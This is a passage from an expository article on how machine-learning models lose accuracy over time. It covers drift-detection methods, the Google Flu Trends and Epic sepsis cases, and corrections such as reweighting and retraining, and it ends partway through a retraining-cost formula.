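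The small losses on arXiv may also come from the shared encoder, RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. A model "trained through 2000" therefore contained a component that had learned from much later text, and a real model from 2000 would probably have lost more accuracy. A time-ordered test needs every part of the model to predate the cutoff, including parts made by someone else.

### Earlier evidence and the 91% figure

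*Wild-Time* had measured similar losses four years earlier, using a single split date for each of six tasks involving portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 98.0% before 1970 to 79.5% afterwards on the portraits, and from 58.1% to 54.1% on the satellite images. The average drop over the six tasks was 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, which is less than the 20% in the paper's abstract.

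Even the lower figure can't be used to estimate how common such losses are, because the researchers accepted only datasets with a substantial drop and chose the split date with the largest gap. Those choices make sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies, but they make the average drop larger than it would be for datasets and dates picked at random.

NannyML, a company that makes software for monitoring models, published a blog post in 2023 titled *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*. The figure comes from an experiment by Vela, Sharp and colleagues in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), not from a survey of models that companies were using. They combined four standard methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) with 32 datasets, and counted each of the 128 combinations as one case. The datasets covered weather in Basel (two), waiting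 times at outpatient facilities (four), departure delays at US airports (15) and share prices (11). Flights and shares account for 104 of the 128 cases.

To measure degradation, Vela and colleagues picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and recorded the model's mean squared error (MSE). They then measured the error again on data from dT days later and calculated

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

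A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. The researchers ran 20,000 such simulations with random dates and model ages, then plotted how the ratio changed as models got older. They report degradation in 91% of cases but don't say how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count. In a separate chart, they count a model as accurate while its error is less than double the original, but they don't apply that rule to the 91% figure.

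The ratio can also rise when the predictions are no less useful than before. If a share price doubles and the typical error stays at 2% of the price, the squared error quadruples. But the researchers also made degradation less likely by excluding datasets with abrupt changes and keeping only combinations that predicted well at the start. The result is good evidence that models can get worse on data that look stable, but no one should expect the 91% rate to hold for a company's own systems.

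The individual curves are more useful than the percentage. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose abruptly, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. For some models, the average error hardly changed, but the spread between good and bad cases widened. For some flight and hospital models, the error rose and fell in a yearly cycle, so a test six months after training could give a very different result from a test after twelve. Training a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year made the cycle stronger and its peaks higher.

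### Separating age from difficulty

All of these scores compare a model with its own earlier performance, so they can overstate or understate how much accuracy it has lost. In *Drift Happens*, every family of models trained through 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. The convolutional networks gained 5.3 points. The models can't have improved with age, so the 1978 portraits were probably harder to classify than most later ones.

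In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) raise the opposite possibility, that later cases are harder even for a new model, as the clinic's older patients may have been. They argue that the usual measure, the gap between in-distribution and future accuracy, reflects both the model's age and the difficulty of the data, and that researchers have largely underestimated the effect of difficulty.

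Comparing the old model with a freshly trained one, as with the delivery model, separates the effect of the model's age from changes in the difficulty of the cases. In the last column of the example matrix, three models score 78, 85 and 92 on the same cases from period 3, so difficulty can't explain the differences. The oldest model is 14 points behind the newest, but it has lost only 12 points since its own period. The loss is smaller than the gap because period 3 is slightly easier, with the newest model scoring 92 there compared with the oldest model's 90 in period 1.

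Suppose that period 3 had been much harder and had lowered every model's accuracy by 12 points. The last column would be 66, 73 and 80.

| Measure | Original example | Harder period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest model's drop since period 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Decay of the whole matrix | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Oldest model's gap to a fresh model in period 3 | 14 | 14 |

Only the last row is unaffected. The loss due to a model's age in period j is therefore M_jj − M_ij, the score of a model trained through that period minus the score of the old one. In practice, a harder period rarely lowers every model's score by the same number of points, so the effects of age and difficulty are harder to separate than they are here.

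Iovine and colleagues divide the old model's accuracy by that of models trained on later periods, instead of subtracting one from the other, and average over those periods. In one of their experiments on the yearbook portraits, accuracy around 1970 was about 99% in-distribution and 77% on later years. The old model had about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on those later years, which implies that the newer models reached about 86%. So roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits and nine from the model's age. The ratio understates the loss from age because guessing gets half of the portraits right. If we count only accuracy above that level, the old model kept about 75% of what a newer one achieved.

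The mixed-period training in *Wild-Time* serves the same purpose. On news headlines, accuracy had dropped from 79.4% to 70.4%, and mixed training brought it back to 78.1%, so the age of the training data accounts for most of the loss. The paper's text reports better results from mixed training on all six tasks, but its figures show this on only five. The exception is hospital readmission, where the model trained on earlier patients scored 61.3% and the one also trained on later patients scored 57.2%, so the 11.7-point drop on that task is not evidence that the model was out of date.

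The choice of comparison also matters across many tasks. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined 1,010 prediction tasks, each for one medical outcome in one year. For each task, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. The new model was better by a reliable and clinically meaningful margin in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A simpler method, checking only whether the old model's own score had dropped, flagged 72 tasks. It included 35 tasks where the new model was not better by that margin and missed 61 of the 98 where it was.

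One of the missed cases was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The share of patients who had one fell that year from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model's score went up, so nothing seemed wrong, but a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still.

The 9.7% is consistent with the 91% because Ji and colleagues compared models that were only a year old with fresh ones, and counted a difference only if it reached a minimum size. They also found that an overall score can miss a problem in part of the population. In 93.0% of the tasks, the old model did worse for some group of patients. Their software searched for the groups where the old model seemed weakest, then confirmed the difference on patients it had held back.

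In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small language models (411 million weights each) on web text from one year at a time. They then measured how much worse each model predicted another year's text than the model trained on that year did. The difference was smallest between neighbouring years and grew steadily as the gap between years widened. It was larger when an older model was tested on newer text than when a newer model was tested on older text. The larger loss is the one that affects deployed models, because they are used on text newer than their training data.

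A model's score can also vary with the date of the questions for reasons other than outdated knowledge. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on more recent questions in a set based on news articles from 2007 to 2020. The models came out in 2026, years after the last of these articles, so their knowledge was not going out of date from 2007 to 2020. On a test of predicting scientific citations, the same models did worse on more recent papers.

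A fresh model is a fair standard only if it trains on about as much data as the old one. In *Drift Happens*, each later model trains on all the earlier data plus more, so part of its advantage may come from having more data rather than newer data. Vela and colleagues avoid this by always training on one year of data, and Thomas and colleagues by giving every model the same amount of text. The opposite mistake is to train the fresh model on too little data. If only a few weeks of recent records exist, it will score badly, which will make the period look difficult and the old model look up to date.

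The gap between an old model and a fresh one shows how much a team could gain by retraining, while the old model's raw score on later periods shows the performance users will experience, whatever the cause. Recent test results are the best guide to that later score. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that predicting each year's score from the previous year's alone gave an average error about a third smaller than using the mean of all earlier years. On a benchmark of programming problems, forecasts from year-old results were more than twice as far off as forecasts from the previous month's.

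## Noticing a change while the system is running

Tests on past records can show how quickly a model tends to lose accuracy, but they can't detect changes that happen after those records end, such as a new bridge opening. Once a model is in use, its operator sees the new inputs and the predictions, and may later learn the right answers. The choice of monitoring method depends mostly on how long those answers take to arrive. A grocer gets them quickly enough to track the model's errors directly. A bank waiting to see which loans default has to look for signs of trouble in the loan applications, and these are less reliable than measured errors.

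### When the right answers arrive quickly

An error rate always varies a little by chance, so an operator needs a rule for how large a rise to take seriously. In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a widely used one, the Drift Detection Method. If a share p of the first i cases were errors, the standard deviation of that share is

s = √( p(1 − p) / i ).

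The software updates p and s after every case and stores their values from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min. After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the cases since the warning.

Suppose a model's best point so far is 100 errors in its first 1,000 cases. Then p_min is 10% and s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95%. The warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is 12.85%. If the error rate on new cases doubles to 20%, the warning comes after just over 100 more cases and the alarm after about 240. By then the model has made 148 errors in 1,240 cases, so p is 11.94%, s is 0.92%, and their sum has just passed the alarm level.

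A long record of good results delays the alarm, because p averages over all cases since the start. If the model had been wrong in 1,000 of its first 10,000 cases, the alarm level would be lower, at 10.9%, but the alarm would take about 640 cases to go off after the same doubling.

Gama and colleagues tested the rule on eight artificial datasets. In one, the inputs are random points in a square, a curve separates the two classes, and after 1,000 cases the classes swap sides. Without detection, a neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9%, which is close to guessing. With detection, it ended at 1.9%. This change is easy to notice, since a model that was nearly always right becomes nearly always wrong. The researchers also used real records from an Australian electricity market, where nobody knew whether or when changes had happened. Decision trees trained on all the records misclassified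 23.5% of the final week's cases, compared with 19.9% for trees trained on the period the method selected.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", deals with the problem of the long record. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than a set margin, it drops the older results. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to choose its length in advance. For n₀ older results and n₁ newer ones, n in total, the basic margin is

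ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ),

where δ is the chance of a false alarm that the operator will accept at each step. With 1,000 older results at a 10% error rate and δ at 5%, ADWIN needs about 1,600 new cases to confirm a rise to 20%, but only about 70 to confirm a rise to 40%. The basic margin is cautious, and Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a tighter one that needs fewer cases.

The Drift Detection Method is faster in this example, but it gives no such guarantee about false alarms. After every case, it compares the current error rate with the model's lowest so far, which may have been partly luck. Over thousands of comparisons, chance alone will sometimes push the error rate past the threshold. The method raised no alarm on a census dataset collected at one point in time, but one dataset is little evidence about false alarms in general. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) say that current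 detectors miss few real changes but still raise many false alarms.

The Drift Detection Method also responds only to rising error, so it would not have flagged the 2020 colonoscopy model, whose score improved even though the model was out of date.

### Comparing the inputs

When labels (the right answers) come late or never, an operator can compare recent inputs with the training inputs. A two-sample test estimates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of inputs came from the same distribution. Operators commonly raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%.

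For a single numerical input, such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard choice. It compares the share of patients below each age in the two sets of records, and its statistic is the largest difference. Suppose that 80% of the training patients and 70% of recent patients are under 60, and that the shares differ less at every other age. The statistic is then 0.10. With n patients in each set, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n). That is 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.06 for 1,000, so the test would detect this change with 1,000 patients in each set but not with 100.

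An image has thousands of inputs, one for each pixel, and few of them are informative alone. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing images before testing for a change. They took two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and altered the test images in ten ways. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed images of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

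The best method overall used the classifier that was already making the predictions. The classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and the method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probabilities. Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so the method applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Another method trained a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones. If the domain classifier does better than guessing on images it hasn't seen, the two sets must differ.

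| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Only the classifier's chosen class | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of the large changes and 14% of the small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected all the large ones and 54% of the small ones. A label shift made by removing images of one class was hard to detect. The method detected it in 7% of trials with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

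These results are useful to anyone who already runs a classifier, because the classifier can also detect shift without further training. A more elaborate test of all the condensed values together did no better overall than testing them separately. But the experiments covered only images, grouped into artificial batches. Rabanser and colleagues left continuous streams for later work, since neighbouring records in a stream resemble each other and ordinary two-sample tests assume independence.

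### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An input test can show that something has changed, but not how many predictions are now wrong. One way to estimate this without labels is to use the model's confidence. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, for example, 80% of them are right, so its average confidence on new cases is an estimate of its accuracy on them.

This method works for the clinic whose patients grew older. Suppose the model's average confidence is 95% for young patients and 80% for old ones, matching its error rates of 5% and 20%. When the share of old patients rises from 20% to 70%, average confidence falls from 92% to 84.5%. The estimated error is then 15.5%, which is exactly right because only the mix of patients changed.

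Many models are overconfident, and a common variation allows for this. The operator uses labelled records to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those records above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on the new cases.

Both versions assume that a given level of confidence still means what it meant on the labelled records, and other types of shift break this assumption. In the example of the rarer disease, half of all alarms were true at 10% prevalence, so a calibrated model would attach 50% confidence to each. At 2% prevalence, that confidence implies that 58 of the 116 alarms per 1,000 people tested are true, but only 18 are. The model's confidence also doesn't reveal the error under the new definition of sepsis. The model still flags 100 patients with the same confidence as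 before, which suggests 90 true cases when there are 60.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make the estimate wrong, even when the right answer for each input stays the same. Engineers can check calibration only on labeled cases. A model may be just as confident about a kind of patient it has never seen, yet be wrong far more often.

### Why some changes are undetectable without labels

The new definition of sepsis is one of the changes that no method can detect from the inputs alone. Suppose two hospitals have the same model and the same mix of patients. Nothing has changed at the first hospital since training, but at the second a new definition has changed which patients count as having sepsis. Without labels, a monitor can base its alarms only on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Predictions and confidence scores add no information, because the fixed model computes them from those same inputs.

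Since the inputs follow the same distribution in both hospitals, any particular set of patient records is equally likely to appear in either. The monitor will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both:

P(alarm | the definition changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed).

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate. A monitor that gives false alarms 5% of the time will detect the new definition 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The equation holds for every n, so collecting more unlabelled records doesn't help.

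The operator needs another source of information. Someone may read that the definition has changed. The operator can also pay for a few labels. If doctors review 100 randomly chosen cases a week and the model's error rate is normally 10%, they should find about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of three, so a week with 20 errors would be a strong sign of a change. Some inputs also contain past answers, which can reveal a change. For example, in the delivery model that uses last week's average travel time, that input would change soon after the bridge opened.

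Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, as it did in the pandemic, and an input test can then give a useful alarm. But the test detects only the change in the inputs, so it would give the same alarm if the right answers had stayed the same.

### Alarms about harmless changes

The opposite problem is an alarm about a real change that does little damage. A two-sample test gets more sensitive as the number of records grows. With a million patients in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to about 0.002, so the test would flag a drop from 80% to 79.8% in the share of patients under 60. At the clinic's error rates, that drop would raise the total error only from 8% to 8.03%.

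Rabanser and colleagues found a shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades. Its training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution, but statistical tests detected a difference. Many of the most unusual images showed the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and centred in the test set. Comparing the two groups of sixes directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, yet the classifier handled both groups well. In another experiment, a model was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and used on photographs taken from the other, and the tests detected the change even though accuracy did not fall.

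Running many tests adds false alarms. A company that tests each of its delivery model's 225 inputs every day at the 5% level should expect about 11 alarms a day when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction removes most of these, but it doesn't help with changes that are real but trivial.

One remedy is to measure the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The *dashi* library by Fernández-Narro and colleagues calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between batches of records, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A drop in the share of young patients from 80% to 79.8% gives a distance of about 0.002, while the clinic's drop from 80% to 30% gives 0.44. More records make these figures more precise but don't inflate them. A large distance doesn't prove that the model is performing worse, since it may do equally well on both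 age groups.

Finding out whether a change has harmed the model's performance requires labels, though perhaps only a few. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the domain classifier to pick the new cases that look least like the old ones, and having someone label those. If the model does badly on them, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labeling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the cases. Because the selected cases are the most unusual ones, an operator who treats the model's accuracy on them as its accuracy on all cases may overestimate the harm.

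Another approach is to track both changes in the inputs and losses in performance. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests this on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. The system retrained the model whenever the inputs had changed severely, but after a moderate change it acted only if the model's probabilities had also become unreliable. This cut the cost of updates by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and the model became only slightly worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

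The 73% saving is uncertain, partly because it depends on the researchers' assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. They also chose the alarm thresholds after seeing how the inputs and errors had changed over the whole period, which a lender starting in 2010 could not have done. A lender using the method must also know how each year's loans turned out before deciding what to do next, but borrowers may default much later.

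### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, the share of doctor visits in the United States that involved flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measures this share from the weekly reports of nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. According to *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019), the CDC publishes its first figure six days after each week ends and revises it as late reports come in. Google's estimates were available sooner, and they could be checked against the CDC's figures soon afterward.

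The relationship between searches and flu changed after Google fitted its Flu Trends model, and the estimates became too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google's estimate was above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely, the estimate would have been too high in about 54 weeks. Errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so the weeks are not independent evidence, but a running count of overestimates would still have raised suspicion long before the period ended.

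Google did not use the CDC figures this way. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) explained that Google had retrained the original model once a year, left it running through the season, and evaluated it at the end. The problem became widely known early in 2013, when *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Monitoring the inputs would probably have been less useful than checking the estimates, because flu searches rise every winter and, without the CDC figures, it is hard to tell whether a larger rise means more people are ill or more people are searching.

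Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which they thought had led worried people to search more. In 2013 they changed the model to dampen sudden spikes linked to the news, and changed how they fitted it. Lazer and colleagues doubted the explanation. The estimate had already been about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, before the wave of coverage that Google blamed, and coverage during earlier outbreaks such as the 2009 swine flu pandemic had probably been at least as heavy. They thought changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. If a search engine starts suggesting flu treatments to anyone who types "cough", for example, searches for flu treatments will go up even if no more people have the flu.

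The update reduced the errors without removing the pattern. In the following season the estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues then tried a model that combined Google's estimates with the CDC's earlier figures, Google's recent errors and the time of year. Its average error was 0.085 percentage points, compared with 0.211 for Flu Trends alone. One national season was too short to rule out chance, but the improvement also appeared in most of the regions they examined and was statistically significant across them.

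Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had made Flu Trends look worse than it was. Earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, but health officials had only the incomplete first figures when they made decisions. Those first figures are also imperfect estimates. Outside the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the first CDC figures. In 2012–13, it was about 33 times as large.

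Kandula and Shaman also corrected each Google estimate using Google and CDC figures from the preceding weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the corrected estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* supports this approach, reporting that adding Flu Trends data to a constantly refitted model reduced its average error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period. Critics and defenders of Flu Trends disagree about how badly it failed, but both found that the searches contained useful information and that recent CDC data could correct much of the error.

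Google adopted this idea for the 2014–15 season with a model that took in CDC data as the season progressed. Kandula and Shaman found that it did not markedly improve on the earlier versions. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it was ending the public website, and it began passing its search data to research groups and the CDC instead. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

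### The Epic sepsis alert

During the pandemic, hospital staff had to switch off the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alert in the medical-records software sold by Epic Systems. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

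In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations and filled with COVID-19 patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan Hospital reported far more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) credit the decision to the hospital's clinical AI oversight committee, chaired by their co-author Karandeep Singh.

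*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reconstructed what a monitor could have shown at Michigan and 23 other hospitals, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Time relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
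| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Which number a hospital monitors affects how soon it notices a change. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still normal because there were fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. After two weeks, that share was well above its usual 9% to 10%. Both numbers can be calculated without a diagnosis, so a hospital can track them in real time.

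Cancelled operations explain only part of the rise. Even if the patients who stayed away had been in hospital and none had triggered an alert, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14% instead of 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from the patients who were in hospital during the outbreak, many of whom were severely ill.

It is less clear that the model had become inaccurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and write that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. They also mention changes in patient demographics, which would be a covariate shift. Wong and colleagues, who again included Singh, did not measure accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff have little time, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.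 The alerts had stopped being useful, so the nurses' reports were a good reason to pause the system even without proof that its accuracy had fallen.

### Monitoring clinical models since the pandemic

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance varied a lot between institutions, and the many false alerts were still a burden. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. A hospital that relied on results from elsewhere would not know how well the model normally performs on its own patients, so it would have no baseline for judging a later fall.

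The normal level also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, gave an AUC of 0.86. Counting every score gave 0.62, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second. A hospital that changed methods between two reports could easily mistake the difference for a failing model. Longer hospital stays could also distort monitoring based on the highest score, since a patient with more scores has more chances to exceed the threshold.

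Detectors based on inputs have had some success with medical images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* used 186,266 photographs of the retina and concluded that effective tools exist for finding clinically relevant shifts. However, the study simulated the shifts, and it recommends trying the tools on past shifts from a deployed system before relying on them for live monitoring.

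Finlayson and colleagues recommend combining such tools with people who can notice problems. IT staff should flag changes to records software that could affect a model, and doctors and nurses should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. Before using a model in a new setting, a hospital can run it without showing anyone the output and compare the predictions with what happens to the patients. The committee that receives reports should also reply to the staff who sent them, so they know someone has noted their concern.

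## Correcting or retraining the model

The most general way to fix an out-of-date model is to retrain it on recent cases with known answers, but that can be expensive, and the answers may not exist yet. Under covariate shift or label shift, some relationships in the old data still hold, so a team can often correct the model using recent inputs without their answers.

| Change | Remedy | What it needs from the new period |
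|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Give more weight to old records that resemble the new cases | Inputs |
| Label shift | Estimate the new class frequencies and adjust the predicted probabilities | Inputs |
| Concept shift | Learn a correction or a new model | Inputs with right answers |

### Covariate shift: reweighting the old records

Under covariate shift, the old records still show the right answer for each input, but they contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. The aim is to minimise the expected loss over the new distribution,

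R_new(f) = Σ P_new(x) P(y|x) L(f(x), y),

where L is the loss and the sum covers every combination of input and answer. Multiplying and dividing by P_old(x) gives

R_new(f) = Σ P_old(x) P(y|x) · w(x) · L(f(x), y), with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

This is an average over the old distribution, with each record weighted by w(x). A team can therefore train the model for the new cases using the old answers, and needs the new inputs only to estimate w.

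In the clinic whose share of old patients rose from 20% to 70%, each young patient's record gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each old patient's record a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The 800 young patients then count as 300 and the 200 old ones as 700. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 390 here, so the weighted records are roughly as informative as 390 records drawn from the new mix of patients. Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient at once, and it doesn't help with patients whose symptoms are ambiguous.

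If the old data contain no similar cases, P_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Reweighting trips from before 27 July could not train the delivery model to account for an open bridge.

Even when weights exist, they can be too large to use. Suppose only 10 of the clinic's 1,000 records were for old patients. Each would need a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20. One wrong diagnosis among those ten records would count for 7% of the training data. Capping the largest weights makes the result less erratic, but the model fits the new mix less exactly.

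With many inputs, the weights are hard to estimate. One method uses a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new cases. If it gives a case a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, warn that such a classifier isn't guaranteed to produce correct weights. They add that a team may prefer an unweighted model with a known bias to a weighted one that varies wildly with the sample.

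### Label shift: estimating the new frequencies

Lipton and colleagues wrote mainly about label shift. They describe a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes, but its developers know from labelled records how often it makes each kind of mistake.

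Under label shift, a fixed model still flags the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy ones. For a test with 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a prevalence of π,

alarm rate = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π,

and therefore π = (alarm rate − 0.1) / 0.8. If the alarm rate falls from 18% to 11.6%, prevalence has fallen from 10% to (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. Nobody needs a single new diagnosis to find this out. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and a computer solves them together.

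The clinic can then adjust each predicted probability by multiplying the patient's odds by 9/49, the factor by which this fall in prevalence changes them. A predicted probability of 80% means odds of 4, which become 0.73, or a probability of 42%. A patient is now more likely ill than healthy only if the model's original prediction was above about 84.5%. This adjustment takes seconds, but it requires that the model's probabilities were calibrated before the change. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model, weighting each old record by the new frequency of its class divided by the old frequency. Their method of estimating the frequencies works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

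The method assumes that the shift is a label shift, that every class in the new data also occurs in the old data, and that the model can tell the classes apart. A test with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity raises an alarm for half of all patients whatever the prevalence, so its alarm rate can't be used to estimate it. Weak tests also magnify chance errors. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 2% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity were only 60%, the same error in the alarm rate would move the estimate four times as far. The result can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set the weight to zero.

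Lipton and colleagues tested their method on images of digits and objects, using class frequencies they had changed. Its estimates improved faster with more data than those of an earlier method, whose software could not handle more than about 8,000 training images. But because the researchers created the shifts, the first assumption was true by design, and it may be false in a hospital. Applying the formula to the Epic alerts of spring 2020 would have attributed the whole rise in alerts to more sepsis, although COVID-19 may have changed what an alert meant. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the old records by class and testing whether their inputs now look like the new ones. They also advise correcting only after a test has detected a shift, since a noisy correction can make a good model worse.

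### Concept shift: new answers

Reweighting old records can't correct a concept shift, because some of their labels are no longer right. Under the new definition of sepsis, an old record labelled "sepsis" might belong in either class, and the inputs alone don't show which.

The number of new answers needed depends on how complicated the change is. If the Al Asayel bridge takes a constant 15 minutes off every trip on its route, engineers need to learn only one number. If individual trips vary with a standard deviation of two minutes, 25 trips are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.4 minutes. If the saving depends on the hour, the weather and the direction of travel, engineers need enough trips to learn each effect.

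When the definition of a label changes, a team can sometimes relabel old records. If a hospital's files contain the measurements of organ function that the new sepsis criteria use, its staff can apply the new definition to past patients and retrain the model on years of corrected labels. Relabeling would not work for a new treatment, because old records don't contain information about how past patients would have responded to it.

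### How much history to keep

Using more records reduces the effect of chance, but the older ones may reflect patterns that no longer hold. Suppose roadworks make a route one minute slower every week, and the delivery company estimates the current travel time by averaging its trips from the last n weeks. The average trip in that window is n/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags by n/2 minutes. If the company records 16 trips a week and single trips have a standard deviation of eight minutes, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 8/√(16n) = 2/√n minutes.

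| Window | Lag | Chance error | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 2 weeks | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 weeks | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 weeks | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The best window here is two weeks. If the route slowed by only an eighth of a minute a week, the best window would be eight weeks. So a team can use a shorter window if it doubles its data collection, and should keep more history if conditions change slowly.

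A sudden change calls for removing only the data it made outdated. Trips made over the Al Asayel route before the opening are misleading however many there are, but the 70% of trips that go elsewhere are still good, and deleting them would make the model worse. Seasonal changes are a reason to keep at least a year of data, so that the training set includes the last winter before the next one. A team can compare windows with the time-ordered tests it already uses to measure decay, training on each window in turn and testing on the period that follows.

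### An interval for routine retraining

If a model loses accuracy steadily, its owner can calculate how often to retrain. Suppose that the cost of decay grows by k per week, so that a model t weeks old costs kt per week more than a fresh one. Over an interval of T weeks, decay costs kT²/2 in total. Adding the cost of one retrain, R, and dividing by T gives the average weekly cost:

C(T) = kT/2 + R/T.

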